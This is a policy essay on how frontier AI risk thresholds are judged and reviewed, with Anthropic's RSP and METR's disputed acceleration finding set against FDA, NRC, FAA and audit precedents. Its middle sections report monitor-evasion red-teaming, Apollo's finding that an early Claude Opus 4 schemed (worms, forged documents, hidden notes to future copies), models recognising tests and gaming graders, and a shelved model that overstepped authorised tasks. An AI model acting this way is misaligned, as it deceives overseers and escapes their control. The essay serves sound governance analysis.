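Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Staff specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release next. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument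 that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

The officer who judges whether a model meets the policy also decides what the policy means and proposes changes to it, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. The NRC also writes its own criteria and rules on whether they are met, but unlike an AI developer, it does not sell the products it judges.

Under the policy, outside reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, where they disagree and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the requirement depends on the company's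 own judgment. The Trust can also request a review, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion normally arrives after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, and describes the practice as an experiment.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case, a structured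 argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Developer | Who rules that a threshold is crossed | Who approves release | Weight of outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and Trust in one case | Reviewers publish an opinion, normally after the decision |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can reverse | Evidence that OpenAI seeks when it thinks a release warrants it |
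| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Company staff, using internal tests | Internal governance body | Evidence that the company may seek |

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that its board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's thresholds. This gives the committee more power than the framework alone does. The committee's separation from management is a real safeguard, but its members are still directors of the organisation.

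### A threshold of twice the speed

The threshold that METR and Anthropic disagreed over in November 2026 concerns AI that speeds up the building of better AI. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires all of the following:

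- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before such help.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

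Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as previously took two. Anthropic gives the example of a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would gain 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

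Anthropic revised this wording on July 8, one week before the date that its August report covered. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate stays constant or falls. Anthropic argued that the trend might then continue. That is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one faster. But the revision also removed one way of crossing the threshold, and nobody outside Anthropic had to approve it. By contrast, Southern Nuclear had to ask the NRC before it could swap nitrogen for compressed air in a test at Vogtle.

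The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

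The two sides were therefore closer than their public statements implied. METR's published verdict, that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, was similar to a sentence in Anthropic's private report. METR and Anthropic could draw different conclusions from the same numbers because the policy doesn't specify how certain anyone has to be. Given an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty, a decider can reasonably conclude "probably not" and a tester "plausibly yes." By contrast, when a coating at Vogtle narrowly missed its required density, the company had to justify its use to the NRC.

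### The evidence for a doubling

METR also published its own estimate of the speed-up. Most of its team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that 1.3 or three times the earlier rate would not have surprised it.

Part of the evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

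The choice of baseline also matters because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was. The policy guards against this by comparing progress with the fastest sustained period as well as the expected rate. METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 does not provide quite the same safeguard.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

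We cannot tell from these October figures whether the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, because AI's contribution was apparently growing in between. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its official view, went further than the review, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

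### What a different ruling would have changed

METR could agree that catastrophic risk was low and still think Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold, because Anthropic designed it to give warning before the danger arrives. If Anthropic had decided that its models had crossed the threshold, any heavily redacted report would have required outside review. The plan for such models also includes ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, and more thorough tests of the models' behaviour.

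The ruling would not have required Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but it cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to keeping absolute risk acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic says it changed this because, if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

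That argument about competition has some merit, but it also leaves a tester's finding on this threshold with little effect beyond more scrutiny and planned safeguards. As with an adverse opinion on a listed company's controls, mild consequences reduce the pressure on the tester to overlook problems, but also the company's reason to avoid crossing the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X. In the post, reported by the Associated Press and quoted by Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to verify, but defended them, saying that the missing details had commercial value and would help rivals speed up. The reply came from one of the two people who make the final ruling.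 Anthropic's policy does not require a reply or set a deadline for one, whereas the FAA has 90 days to answer the NTSB.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's access for this work lasted from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models, so it could not repeat the tests. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges repeated the chimney readings themselves.

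METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but METR conceded that they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

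The terms have varied from one review to the next:

| Review | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, 2025 | Anthropic redacted its own report, but METR saw the missing passages and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate |
| Four developers' internal AI agents, February to March 2026 | Each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
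| Misalignment section of the August 2026 report | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
| Automated research section of the same report | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

The details of the pilot come from Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Deep access therefore doesn't have to lead to heavy redactions like those in November. Those redactions probably reflect the subject, since a competitor would gain far more from learning how Anthropic speeds up its research than how well it watches its agents. This is a problem because Anthropic also has a strong interest in the answer to the question the public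 can see least about.

Anthropic's policy gives reviewers more freedom than some of these terms do. They may not reveal confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may otherwise publish freely, including about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Jurkovic and colleagues said they had agreed to the veto before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and they expected later work to have different terms.

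### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it meets this requirement more easily than most, but it still needs developers' permission for any access.

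OpenAI has embedded evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining them. Together, the four cover deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities and models' internal workings, which no single evaluator could do equally well.

The most informative example of such access at OpenAI is a test of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat it. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI wrote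 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its leading model at the time.

A METR staff member had done similar work at Anthropic in March, spending three weeks on part of the company's monitoring and security systems and finding several new vulnerabilities. A developer can accept findings like these much more easily than a conclusion that a model should not go on sale, because it can close a monitoring gap within weeks and its engineers want to know about the gap anyway.

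### Advice against deployment

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in situations where deceiving people would help it achieve a goal. Apollo found so much scheming that it advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally", according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and many of the test situations were extreme.

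Anthropic said that the early version had a flaw that made it too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had largely fixed this. It released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not release, so the release did not straightforwardly overrule it. The case more closely resembles the FDA granting approval after a negative panel vote and new data, without reconvening the panel. Readers had mainly Anthropic's own tests as evidence that the fix had worked. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, since few people would otherwise have known about it.

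In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, on the basis of its own tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

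The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons without an outside order. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because a company that releases a model despite poor internal results has no reason to announce it. OpenAI's staff did the testing and its managers made the decision, so the outcome depended on the managers' willingness to apply the company's own standard when doing so cost it money.

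### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

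The arrangement is modeled on the oversight of listed companies. A listed company employs internal auditors to check whether its procedures work, and its audit committee hears from both them and the outside audit firm. The PCAOB and the SEC oversee the process.

An AI company's internal safety team resembles an internal audit department, except that safety staff often assess safeguards they built themselves, which internal auditors would not normally do. At Anthropic, the company's own specialists draft the risk reports.

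The outside auditors will face a different problem, because the companies are to hire them a month before the standards for controls are due. Financial auditors, by contrast, start with extensive accounting rules and decades of practice in applying them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra warns that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

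Auditors could still usefully check simpler things, such as whether the safeguards a company describes are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a listed company left an important financial control off for that long, its auditor would probably find a material weakness and have to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls. An outside auditor might have found the lapse in Anthropic's filters sooner.

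Anthropic's Trust comes closest to an audit committee, because it approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review. Its members may be more independent than those of an ordinary audit committee, who are directors of the company. But American law requires listed companies to have an audit committee, whereas Anthropic itself created the Trust and gave it its powers over reviewers.

The largest difference is that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. A company that misses the December deadline, or hires an auditor and ignores its findings, loses only some public standing under the accord. The administration can embarrass such a company, and it is a large customer with other ways of applying pressure. But its use of that pressure depends on the president's priorities, so an auditor could not count on it when writing an unwelcome report.

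### Who outside the company can act on a finding

Legislation gives some outsiders more power than the accord does:

| Law or bill | Who outside the company can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (signed in 2025) | The state's attorney general | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a developer does not follow its own published framework |
| California SB 813 (as introduced in 2025) | Private bodies that the attorney general would designate | Certify developers who volunteer, and withdraw the certificate, which would help a developer defend itself in court |
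| EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Demand documents, test the model, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines |

Under SB 53, the attorney general can enforce a developer's safety framework but cannot improve it. Even if METR's verdict had persuaded California's attorney general that Anthropic had misapplied its threshold, the state would have had to show that Anthropic had breached a standard it wrote and could amend. The private bodies in SB 813 would have had more influence over the standard, but a developer could have avoided them by not applying for a certificate.

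The EU's powers are the strongest of the three. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office can appoint outside experts to test it. The panel resembles an FDA advisory committee, except that it can raise a subject on its own initiative. The Commission, like the FDA, is free to disagree with its advisers.

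The Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the European market. Anthropic's August report also described Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release. A developer may use such a model for months to build its successor before any customer sees it, and the AI Office's power to order a withdrawal from the market would have little effect on that use.

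## Conditions the older arrangements rely on and frontier AI lacks

FDA panels, financial auditors and reactor inspectors work within established systems that have an authority, a rulebook and an accepted way of testing. Frontier AI has some of these, and there are partial substitutes for the rest.

### A decider who can refuse

An FDA advisory panel's vote on a drug matters because the FDA can keep the drug off the market. If the panel reported to the manufacturer instead, its vote would only be advice. Most outside findings on frontier models are only advice to the developer. The same will be true of findings by the auditors hired under the voluntary White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that these auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

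The best reply is that governments can refuse a model when they want to. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and some weeks later it restored Fable with tighter guardrails.

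The United States has a decision-maker outside the AI companies, but no established process for using testers' findings in its decisions. Another private company had warned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Cato, the government justified the controls with verbal evidence, without a report from an expert evaluation. Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It also opposes FDA-style approval for AI but concedes that a formal regime would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

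Congress could supply such a regime. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But a developer can sincerely want that scrutiny without accepting an outsider's refusal to allow a release.

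### A standard the maker did not write

When an auditor calls a company's accounts fair, the auditor means fair under GAAP. AI evaluators have no equivalent standard. Developers write their own thresholds and revise them, as Anthropic did a week before the date of its August report.

It is not clear that anyone else could write better standards yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to build on, because the technology changes too fast. Existing international standards on AI risk mostly address systems that do one job. Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use, much as the FDA approves a drug for a named condition. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of intended uses, and what it can do depends on the prompts people give it and the tools and other software they connect to it.

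The American government has written a framework for reviewing new models but has not published it. The Next Web traces how a planned 90-day mandatory review became a 30-day voluntary one, and then part of this framework. Officials can use a secret standard, but independent evaluators cannot measure a model against it and developers cannot prepare for it.

Aviation suggests a way to start without a complete rulebook. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models the way the FAA approves aircraft, would have the regulator draw up a certification basis for each model while the developer is training it. This would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The proposal lists five major challenges, one of which is making the requirements specific, testable and complete. The FAA wrote special conditions for the 787's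 batteries, but they did not prevent the failures that grounded the aircraft. Still, a short list of requirements that auditors already know how to check, such as protection against theft, would be better than none.

### Tests that measure the right thing

Biogen's trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab measured how much patients declined, which is what patients and doctors care about. The FDA's approval was controversial partly because it relied on reductions in amyloid instead. AI evaluators also rely on a substitute measure, because nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is a catastrophe. They test something they hope will predict one, such as a model's success at planning a difficult laboratory procedure.

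Capability tests can miss what a model is able to do. A model that fails a task might succeed a month later with a better prompt or a new tool. The UK AISI lists several changes after release that can have this effect, including web search, longer inputs, further training for a specialised field, and outside research into getting more from existing models. A test result is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do. Drug trials also miss things, such as rare side effects, but nobody searches for those in order to cause harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that most AI risks involve an adversary. That adversary will look for weaknesses the testers missed.

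A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes an early example in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research puts the rate of such awareness at 1% to 2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

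Hobbhahn reports that a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, and less when they inserted awareness. This is stronger evidence than the rates, because it shows that awareness changes the result. The evidence came from experimental models, however, so the size of the effect in released models is uncertain. Researchers also learn much of what they know about such behaviour from models' written reasoning, so they would miss any awareness that a model did not write down.

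Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The equivalent for AI would be tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, plus monitoring in real use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, so that they do not have to judge by behaviour alone. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, finds that METR, Apollo and the government's own testers lack the time and access to test rigorously, and recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable by people. Deeper access and readable reasoning both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither would show how a model behaves in situations that nobody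 has thought to create.

### A product that changes slowly

Boeing asked the FAA to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in March 2017. The Vogtle Unit 3 nuclear reactor received permission to load fuel ten and a half years after it was licensed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a developer releases a model every two months, the rate Kalkar and colleagues give, it would release about 60 models in the time Unit 3 took.

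An outside evaluator therefore has weeks at best to test a model. Before release, some evaluators have had no access at all, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days. METR's sixteen weeks on the July models were long by comparison. AI Frontiers concludes that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to look for techniques, and recommends looking to finance, where a firm can lose millions in seconds.

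Reactors and aircraft also change after approval, so nuclear regulation still offers a precedent for AI. When Southern Nuclear asked to amend the Vogtle licences, the NRC reviewed the change and not the whole plant. Regulators could do the same for a new model that is a modest update of one they have already examined, and they could start from the UK AISI's list of significant changes when deciding which updates need a new test. They would also need to do a full review at intervals, however small the individual updates looked, because the FAA's reviews of separate changes to the 737 MAX missed their combined effect. A model trained from scratch would always need a full review.

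### A moment before the harm

A type certificate works as a checkpoint because an airliner endangers few people before airlines fly it. Some of the worst risks from AI arise before release. A developer can use a model internally for months, and a thief can steal it as soon as it exists. A trained model is in effect a file of numbers, called weights. *Certified Safe* notes that stealing this file is equivalent to training the model, without the cost.

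The proposal would require approval at several stages. Before training a model above a certain size, the developer would need an authorisation that set out the model's details, a timetable, expected capabilities, and security measures that the regulator had verified. After training, the developer would run the agreed experiments, and the regulator would then issue conditions for release. Staged approval has precedents. The NRC approved Diablo Canyon in steps, and the FAA authorises flight tests before it certifies a design.

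The first gate is the weakest, because a regulator would be ruling on a model that does not yet exist. Engineers could calculate how Vogtle's accumulators should behave before anyone built them, but developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. An early authorisation can still cover security, which does not depend on that prediction. To judge the rest, a regulator would need checks during training. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating capabilities at checkpoints, and Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review training runs for signs of scheming. Developers know their own runs far better than an outsider could, but Apollo argues that an evaluator who worked with several developers could gain expertise that no single developer has reason to acquire. This works only if such reviews become normal practice. Internal use is harder to regulate, because a regulator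 cannot object until it finds out that a company is using an unapproved model.

### Enough testers, and evidence they can publish

Qualified evaluators are still few, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, calls outside assessment of frontier models "relatively nascent". Counting the organisations that take part in tests can overstate how many are qualified. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined three joint exercises by the ten-member international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model, so it may not have been able to repeat the test.

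Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, offer a way to decide which tests a government should run itself. They compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, ranging from airliner certification to company accounts and radio equipment. Public bodies did more of the work where outsiders could suffer severe harm, where the risks were uncertain, where the information was sensitive, and where checking a company's claims was expensive. Private auditors did more where there were many audits to do and the methods were standard. Applied to AI, this gives a division of labour:

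| What the auditor examines | How | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mostly documents on risk management and responsibilities | Private auditors under public supervision |
| Security | Inspection of the systems that protect models and data | Mostly private auditors under public supervision |
| Performance on benchmarks | Standard questions, without access to the model's internals | Private auditors under public supervision |
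| Critical risks, such as help with weapons | Specialists try to draw out dangerous abilities, with deep access | The public body, or experts it appoints |

Stein and colleagues argue that only the last of these combines high stakes with secrets that a government would hesitate to give a private firm. They estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditing staff, and that up to a dozen might work on a single threat. They call this a rough first estimate and based it on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the number would probably be higher now.

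The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. It counts aviation among the regimes where the public body is most involved, yet the 737 MAX showed that a public body can hold formal authority and still leave most of the judging to the company.

A public tester can also lose its independence from the government. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the White House both hears from the testers first and decides which models to restrict, the United States will have moved towards the arrangement France adopted for nuclear safety, but without France's rules separating the experts from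 the board.

Whoever runs the tests needs to be able to disclose results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, citing trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment show how such control can deprive readers of information. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in a position paper on outside evaluation, describe a need for "mutual privacy", because a test set loses its value once developers can see it.

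In financial auditing, investors see a one-page opinion in standard wording but never the auditor's working papers. They can rely on the opinion to some extent because PCAOB inspectors can examine those papers. Apollo suggests a similar arrangement for training runs, in which an outsider would study the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. But nobody yet inspects the evaluators of AI models, so someone reading a conclusion without the evidence can rely only on the evaluator's reputation.

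### Whether to copy the FDA

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who studied the effect of deadlines on FDA reviews, examines the plausibility and pitfalls of approval regulation for frontier AI. In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, they explain that approval regulation leads a company to test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because the regulator probably has a higher bar for launching a product than the company does.

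The argument against copying that mechanism directly is that it depends on a clear standard and on extra tests that can show whether a product meets it. If the standard is vague and the tests are unreliable, companies will do more testing without anyone learning much about safety. Critics add that approval favours large firms that can afford it, and Cato expects regulators to punish companies that are out of political favour. Cato cites the government's recent decision to lift its controls on Fable after private negotiations.

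Supporters of approval have answered most of these points. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they cannot sell without approval, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a routine expense. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends a scheme drawn from the FAA, the FDA and the NRC, in which regulators would deal with a developer at each stage, not only at the end. It says this scheme would be more flexible than its predecessors, but that is more a hope than a finding. The government acted within weeks over Fable, but it did so by working without published criteria.

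*Certified Safe* is least convincing when it answers the objection about delay. It points out that the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even as the agency approved more drugs. But a developer could still release five more models in eleven months. The paper acknowledges this and lists the burden on developers among the problems it cannot easily solve. It argues more convincingly that an experiment on a model, once designed, takes far less time to run than a clinical trial.

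### Where AI is easier to test and to recall

Evaluators can also test an exact copy of the model that customers will use, and they can make as many copies as they like. Gujarat's engineering colleges had to return to a chimney days later, when the plant might have changed its fuel, but a second team testing an AI model can run the same questions on the same weights. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so a careful team would use copies to repeat each one many times, something a trial with patients can't do. A regulator could settle a disagreement between a developer and an evaluator by having a third team rerun the test. All of this requires the evaluator to have a copy of the version that goes on sale. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 concerned an earlier version.

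A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. By contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable for everyone. The ability to withdraw a model makes it more reasonable to approve one for a limited period or a limited group of users, because the decider can correct a mistake quickly.

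The shutdown also disrupted businesses around the world that relied on the model, so a regulator may be slower to use the switch than the technology allows. The switch also works only for models that stay on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues restrict their auditing proposals to models with unpublished weights, since anyone can copy weights once they are public. For open or stolen models, a verdict is useful only if it comes before the weights leave the developer's control.

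## One disputed AI threshold judged under each arrangement

According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic published its report on August 14. METR gave its verdict twelve weeks later. It thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold of doubled progress, although Anthropic had ruled that they had not. The verdict did not require Anthropic to act.

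Nobody can know how Anthropic would have behaved under one of the older arrangements, but the rules of those arrangements show who would have acted and by when, and their records suggest what else would have happened.

### A public vote and a written reply

An FDA-style panel of perhaps a dozen specialists would have read both sides' analyses and met for a day, partly in private because the evidence includes trade secrets. The result would have depended on the question, which Anthropic would have written if it had convened the panel. Most members would probably have agreed that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, since Anthropic came close to saying so in its private report. They might have split evenly on whether a crossing was more likely than not. They could also have voted unanimously that the risk of catastrophe was low, and Anthropic could have quoted only that vote.

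The FDA does not have to answer an advisory panel's vote, but NTSB recommendations get a reply within 90 days. Under that deadline, counted from November 5, Anthropic would have had until February 3, 2027 to say whether it accepted METR's finding in full, in part or not at all, and why. The public would have had the vote tally, the members' explanations and a formal reply in place of a post on X. Having to choose one of the three answers would also make it harder to concede a point without acting on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did this in August, when it accepted versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

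Release and internal use would have continued as before. At the current pace, Anthropic could have released another model before its reply was due.

### An opinion with a consequence attached by rule

An auditor would have examined Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below two, and that gap is well under the 5% at which many financial auditors start to worry. But an auditor also has to consider what an error allows a company to avoid, and whether the threshold applied depended on this small difference. The public version also left out Anthropic's private view that the speed-up might have exceeded two. The auditor seems most likely to have given a qualified opinion, judging the accounts of risk fair except for the description of the speed-up.

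METR thought the February report's conclusion was right but its evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. This resembles a different audit result, in which a financial auditor does extra checks, then gives a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse one on the controls that produced them.

If the law had treated a risk report with a qualified opinion as unfiled, and barred new releases without a valid report, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to accept METR's suggested wording, "roughly two", before publication. The auditor would then have given a clean opinion, and the public would have read a more accurate sentence without learning of the disagreement. METR had eleven weeks of access, so an audited report on the July models would have been unlikely to appear before October, and any release that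 depended on it would have had to wait. Internal use would have changed only if the rule covered it.

### Notice to a regulator

Under the British nuclear rule, a company has to tell the regulator before it rejects its safety committee's advice. Anthropic made its ruling before METR gave an opinion, so the rule would have required an earlier review. The regulator would have received a record of the discussion within 14 days and, if Anthropic still planned to rule that the threshold had not been crossed, a notice with its reasons. The regulator could also have asked for the private report and the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. A notice rule would have let an official obtain it without a subpoena, though the public might have seen nothing.

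Anthropic may not have rejected METR's advice. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and the company could have argued that it agreed a crossing was plausible and that its policy required nothing more. The duty would work here only if it applied whenever a tester found a threshold plausibly crossed and the developer did not treat it as crossed.

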